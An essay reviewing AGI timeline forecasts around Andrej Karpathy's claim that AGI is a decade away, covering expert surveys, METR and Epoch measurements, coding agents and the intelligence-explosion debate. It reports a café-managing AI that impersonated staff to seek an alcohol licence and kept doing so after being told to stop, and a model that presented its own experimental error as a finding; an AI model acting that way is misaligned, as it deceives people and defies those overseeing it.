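The largest difference is in feedback. A model can practise on small tasks because software checks the result at once. Schwarz found it hard to imagine developers taking much less than six months to build an AI that could do a six-month human project, since they would need about that long to produce examples or check the results. This resembles Karpathy's complaint about judging long work by its outcome.

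FutureSearch also made a commercial argument that doesn't depend on what LLMs can learn. In *AI 2027*, a leading lab devotes most of its resources to AI for its own research. FutureSearch doubted that many labs would do this when they could sell products to the public instead. It saw only Anthropic concentrating on faster research, and expected Anthropic to slow down if its models became dangerous. It thought Google was too large and too heavily regulated to race ahead in Anthropic's place.

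However, better products can speed up research as well as pay for it. Anthropic's own staff, for example, use Claude Code, which the company sells. The commercial argument also seems to explain little of FutureSearch's later date. Its forecasters moved their median from 2032 to 2033 to allow for everything their model left out, and Jurkovic and Lifland moved theirs by one and two years respectively for the same reason. Most of the disagreement was about the technical stages in the table.

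Schwarz didn't explain why his own view was closer to the house-party view than his company's median was. In April 2026 he moved his forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. He still thought the commercial distractions and government friction were real, but in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) he asked whether they would "really slow down development that much."

### Useful AI and slow adoption

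Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, was "nodding along" to the interview. He had recently appeared on a panel with Marcus at the Berkeley conference and disagreed with both him and the people there who expected AGI soon. Lee thinks AI is already impressive and the industry will probably be profitable in the long run, but human-level intelligence is not close.

Lee objected particularly to a statistic Marcus had used in *The New York Times*. Researchers at MIT had reported that 95% of companies running AI pilots saw little or no return. Lee found that the failure rate applied to custom tools built for businesses, while pilots using general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. Employees who complained that the custom tools were brittle and didn't fit their work were happy with ChatGPT. This also counts against Marcus's advice to build narrow tools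 for particular problems, at least in offices.

Lee attributed the failures to slow diffusion. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s. In the old factories, one long shaft connected to a steam engine drove every machine. Owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the building and gave each workstation its own motor. The economist Paul David argued in 1990 that computers were going through a similar delay, and American productivity did rise quickly from 1997 to 2004. Lee expects firms to take years to reorganise around AI, and whole economies perhaps decades.

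This is a good answer to people who infer from failed pilots that AI is useless. It is much less informative about when AGI will arrive, because a technology can spread slowly whether its inventors finish it in 2027 or 2045. The comparison also becomes weaker as AI improves, because an AI that could do any employee's job could help reorganise the firm, whereas a motor cannot redesign a factory.

Weber and Renbarger (2025) reached a similar view in *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away*, published in Eric Newcomer's technology newsletter. They wrote that Marcus and Zitron believe generative AI has fundamental limits, whereas Karpathy just expects progress to be incremental and to depend on whether AI is useful enough to justify its cost.

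Weber and Renbarger gave the example of Amazon, which bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012 and has been automating its warehouses since. Amazon now expects robots to replace more than half a million jobs in the coming years. Its progress was slow and involved many technologies besides AI, but the effect on employment could still be enormous. They thought gradual change was probably better for society, though awkward for an industry whose finances depend on promising that transformation is imminent.

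### Surveys of experts

Karpathy's date looks optimistic beside surveys of experts. In late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. AI Impacts defines the two milestones in almost the same way, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly the answers depend on the wording.

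The Forecasting Research Institute has run a more recent survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its panel of 339 experts. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked them about an AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition leaves out the physical work that Karpathy includes but sets a higher standard for office work.

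In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

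The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century that AGI exists. With that included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 50% only by the late 2050s, about two decades after Karpathy's date. However, a majority could take years to agree that AGI exists after someone builds it. Questions that depend on the panel's later opinion are also easy to misread, and in *Introducing LEAP* the Institute had to correct its own account of an earlier one.

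The experts may also be underestimating the speed of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. Software work suits AI unusually well, so this doesn't show that the experts are equally wrong about every other office job.

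FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks more than a dozen detailed forecasts, most by individual researchers and executives. During 2025, several forecasters pushed their dates back, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

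## Did Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents undo the forecast?

Karpathy changed his mind that winter too, though about coding agents rather than his date for AGI. In November 2025 he was writing about 80% of his code by hand and leaving the rest to agents. In December agents were writing about 80%. He now programmed mostly in English, telling a model what to write. The Decoder reports that he called this the biggest change to his work in roughly two decades of programming.

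Karpathy thought Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* recounts an example from a later post. He asked an agent, in plain English, for a dashboard that would analyse video. The agent worked alone for 30 minutes, got past the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program. Three months earlier, he said, the job would have taken a weekend.

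He still had plenty of complaints. The agents had mostly stopped making syntax errors, but they made "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". They built on wrong assumptions without checking them. They didn't ask what he meant or object to a bad instruction, and they might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk".

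A junior developer is close to the employee or intern Karpathy set as his standard in October. But he was comparing only the mistakes that agents and junior developers make. A sloppy intern can ask questions and usually needs less supervision after a few months, whereas an agent without continual learning needs as much as before.

In a 2026 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, Karpathy said that over the December break he had stopped correcting the agents and trusted them more and more. He also said that reading their code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack". *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of the interview, describes a mistake an agent made in MenuGen, his app for illustrating restaurant menus. The agent matched customers' payments to their Google accounts by email address, which fails when a customer uses a different address for each. The program still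 ran, so only a person who thought about the design would have caught the mistake.

### What he took back

The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal and wrote in its headline that Karpathy had dismissed agents as useless in October. Wiblin also says that Karpathy completely reversed his view. Both overstate the change a little. Karpathy was already using agents for routine code in October, and even after changing his mind he still thought they had barely worked before December. His view changed because Anthropic and OpenAI had released better agents, not because he decided he had been wrong about the old ones.

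Karpathy misjudged how quickly agents would improve, at least in programming. He had told Patel that fixing their faults would take a decade, and two months later he was giving them most of his coding. This casts some doubt on his forecast, which rested on his intuition about how long hard problems take. But he had thought programming was the field best suited to AI, so early success there is less surprising than it would be in a field like accounting.

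The change weakens one of his reasons for expecting AGI in ten years. In October he doubted that AI would soon speed up AI research, because coding agents had been poor help with nanochat. Without that doubt, his timelines should be a bit shorter. His other reasons, such as continual learning, physical work and the time society needs to adapt, had little to do with how well an agent writes code. He also did not report a great gain in speed. He said the main effect was that he could do more, including projects that had not been worth the effort before or that he had not known enough to attempt.

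### The move to Anthropic

On 19 May 2026, Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he joined the pretraining team, which runs the large initial training that gives Claude its general knowledge. He was to help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

Seven months earlier he had said that models did poorly at this sort of work because they kept falling back on the usual design when he wanted something new. He presumably now thinks Claude can help. But a faster method would be as useful to a researcher who expects AGI in nine years as to one who expects it in two, so we can't infer his forecast from the job. In his announcement he said only that "the next few years at the frontier of LLMs will be especially formative".

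That announcement, the posts about coding, and the summary of the Sequoia interview neither give a new date for AGI nor withdraw the old one.

In June 2026 roon, the OpenAI employee who had earlier joined the argument about 2% growth, responded to a clip of the October interview by wondering whether Karpathy still held his view on growth. Karpathy could consistently still hold it, because he had applied it even to AGI, and better coding agents alone would not give him a reason to drop it.

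### Steady progress and a sudden change

Wiblin reviewed the year's evidence in a podcast episode recorded on 3 July, including METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR judges length by how long a human professional would need. The length of task AI can complete has doubled about every four months since the middle of 2024. Wiblin found this impressive but also what he had expected, so on this measure nothing unusual happened in December, the month Karpathy singled out.

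Steady improvement can feel sudden. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job about 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes about 78% of the time. Somewhere in between, delegating the job becomes quicker than doing it. Yet the failure rate per step has fallen only by a factor of four. Each of Karpathy's nines is a tenfold reduction, so this is about six-tenths of a nine, which takes 12 to 18 months at his Tesla pace of 20 to 30 months per nine.

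The same arithmetic also shows why he might reasonably have kept a long forecast. If the job has 500 steps, the better agent finishes it only 8% of the time, and it needs another nine of reliability to get back to 78%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents catch some of their own mistakes. But an employee's work runs for months, so an agent that succeeds at a weekend's programming still has much further to go.

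METR's figures have other limits as a guide to replacing staff. Its rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle third. METR's human testers are also new to each program, whereas an employer would be replacing someone who already knows the code and might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time.

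Wiblin was more interested in work without clear instructions or quick feedback. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by giving it businesses to run, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier. It also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no way to cook them, and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence. When the staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

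Most new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AI managed badly. The eggs and the impersonation are stronger evidence, since few owners would keep a manager who did those things. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, the best models went from making about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the test's designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin could not tell whether AI was improving faster at messy work or at clean work, so he did not know whether the gap was closing.

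Altogether, the evidence shortened Wiblin's own timeline by about a year. He now found it plausible that AI could fully automate AI research in 2028, though he still saw a very real chance that progress would be slower and take until the mid-2030s. The same adjustment would move Karpathy's date from 2035 to 2034. Karpathy had been more pessimistic about agents than Wiblin, so perhaps the evidence should have moved him further, but he would need a much larger shift to reach the dates people give at San Francisco house parties.

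Wiblin also explained why people who had seen the same evidence still disagreed by 15 years or more. They don't know how many skills an AI needs before it can run AI research alone, or how much faster the research would then go with the same supply of chips. They disagree about whether current methods can produce AI that has original insights and learns from few examples. Nobody outside the labs seems to know how much training on problems with checkable answers improves a model at everything else.

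Karpathy was still worried about that last problem in the Sequoia interview. He found it "insane" that a model could reorganise 100,000 lines of code and then recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away, when he would presumably need his car there. He thought models did very well in the areas their developers had trained them on and struggled elsewhere. According to the *Playbook*, he thinks everything can be automated eventually and that how easily tasks can be checked mainly determines the order, but this doesn't settle the date.

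Wiblin's review also describes a hardware limit that particularly affects a ten-year forecast. By 2030 the AI industry will be using so much of the world's chips and memory that it can no longer grow by diverting them from phones and games. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress may well slow down. This limit makes AGI in the early 2030s less likely than a smooth trend would suggest, and Karpathy's single number doesn't show whether he took it into account.

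### Whether anyone would hire them

Some people at OpenAI thought their company had met something like Karpathy's hiring standard within a year. Latent Space reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said AGI was here and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the model was finally the automated research intern he had wanted.

Epoch AI tested the same model and five others on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to human staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, both with 65%.

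That does not mean they are two-thirds of the way to being able to do a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human intern might also set the limit too low, but one would hope that somebody planning the experiment would recognise the mistake afterward.

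Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. An employer might well choose either model over a contractor for that task, which is close to what Karpathy asked for.

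The score of zero is partly a result of how Epoch chooses its tasks. In October, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch drops every task that AI masters, the models will keep failing all the remaining tasks until none are left. So the score is good evidence that AI could not replace an Epoch researcher in November 2026, but weaker evidence that it had taken over none of the work.

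The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs. It uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first appeared. Part of the gain came from better software around the models. On this evidence, clients would still have rejected the agent's work on about five projects in six, but agents had become a possible choice for some projects.

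Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, came closer to Brockman's view in November. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) calls the new Claude "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and he says this leaves out the physical world and most actual jobs. Karpathy's definition includes both, so Mollick could be right about Fable 5.2 without Karpathy's AGI being any closer than the other evidence suggests.

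### Choosing experiments

Progress in AI research could make other advances come sooner. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of that research, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from the result.

The study used eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposed the experiments, and a second AI, the same one throughout, wrote the code and ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, also worked with the same coding AI, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

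Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, meaning it reached the same result with less than half the computing time. The figure is uncertain because there were only eight problems, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, most of which was presumably salary.

Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months from then on. Jaffe and Sherburn's statistical test dates the break to 11 December, the same month in which Karpathy stopped writing most of his own code. But the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such break. Scores probably rise slowly toward the end of a run, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much sooner.

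This does not refute Karpathy's complaint about originality. An AI compared 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature and found no case in which a model had invented a new component. But none of the human experts had invented one either. Much useful research consists of combining and adjusting known methods, and Opus 5.5 was better at this than some very capable people. An AI that never had a new idea could therefore still speed up the field for a while.

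It would need more than this skill, though. TasteVal supplies the problem, and choosing one is a large part of research. It also supplies a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Anthropic's own figures, which Wiblin discusses, also suggest a limit. Claude Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers acknowledged they had taken a wrong one, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well.

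When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into a forecasting model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that frontier laboratories, with thousands of processors and much messier goals, would see the same rate of improvement. Epoch AI had said in October that AI could not yet automate AI research but would claim that it could.

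### An intelligence explosion before 2029

At the end of November 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed on Patel's podcast whether AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought this was more than 50% likely. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, put the chance at 10 to 20%, which Patel rounded to about 20% in his introduction.

They differed mainly over how far AI could speed up its own development without more chips. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research completely, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate from there, and thinks faults such as the need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil asks whether better AI could keep finding better methods with a fixed stock of chips and data, with each improvement leading to the next through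 many rounds. He does not think the evidence is good enough to expect it.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than their reputations suggest. Erdil puts the chance of an explosion at 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at 50% or more. Erdil's 20% is odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise his estimate to 50%. Both thought even a 20% chance was high enough that governments should have a plan.

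Erdil's answers also show that a single date can leave out a forecaster's uncertainty. His median for full automation is 2040, later than Karpathy's date for AGI, yet he gives up to a one-in-five chance that AI will overtake all human experts within about two years. Karpathy has never given a probability for that. Erdil predicted that in 2027, the year Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI would be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.
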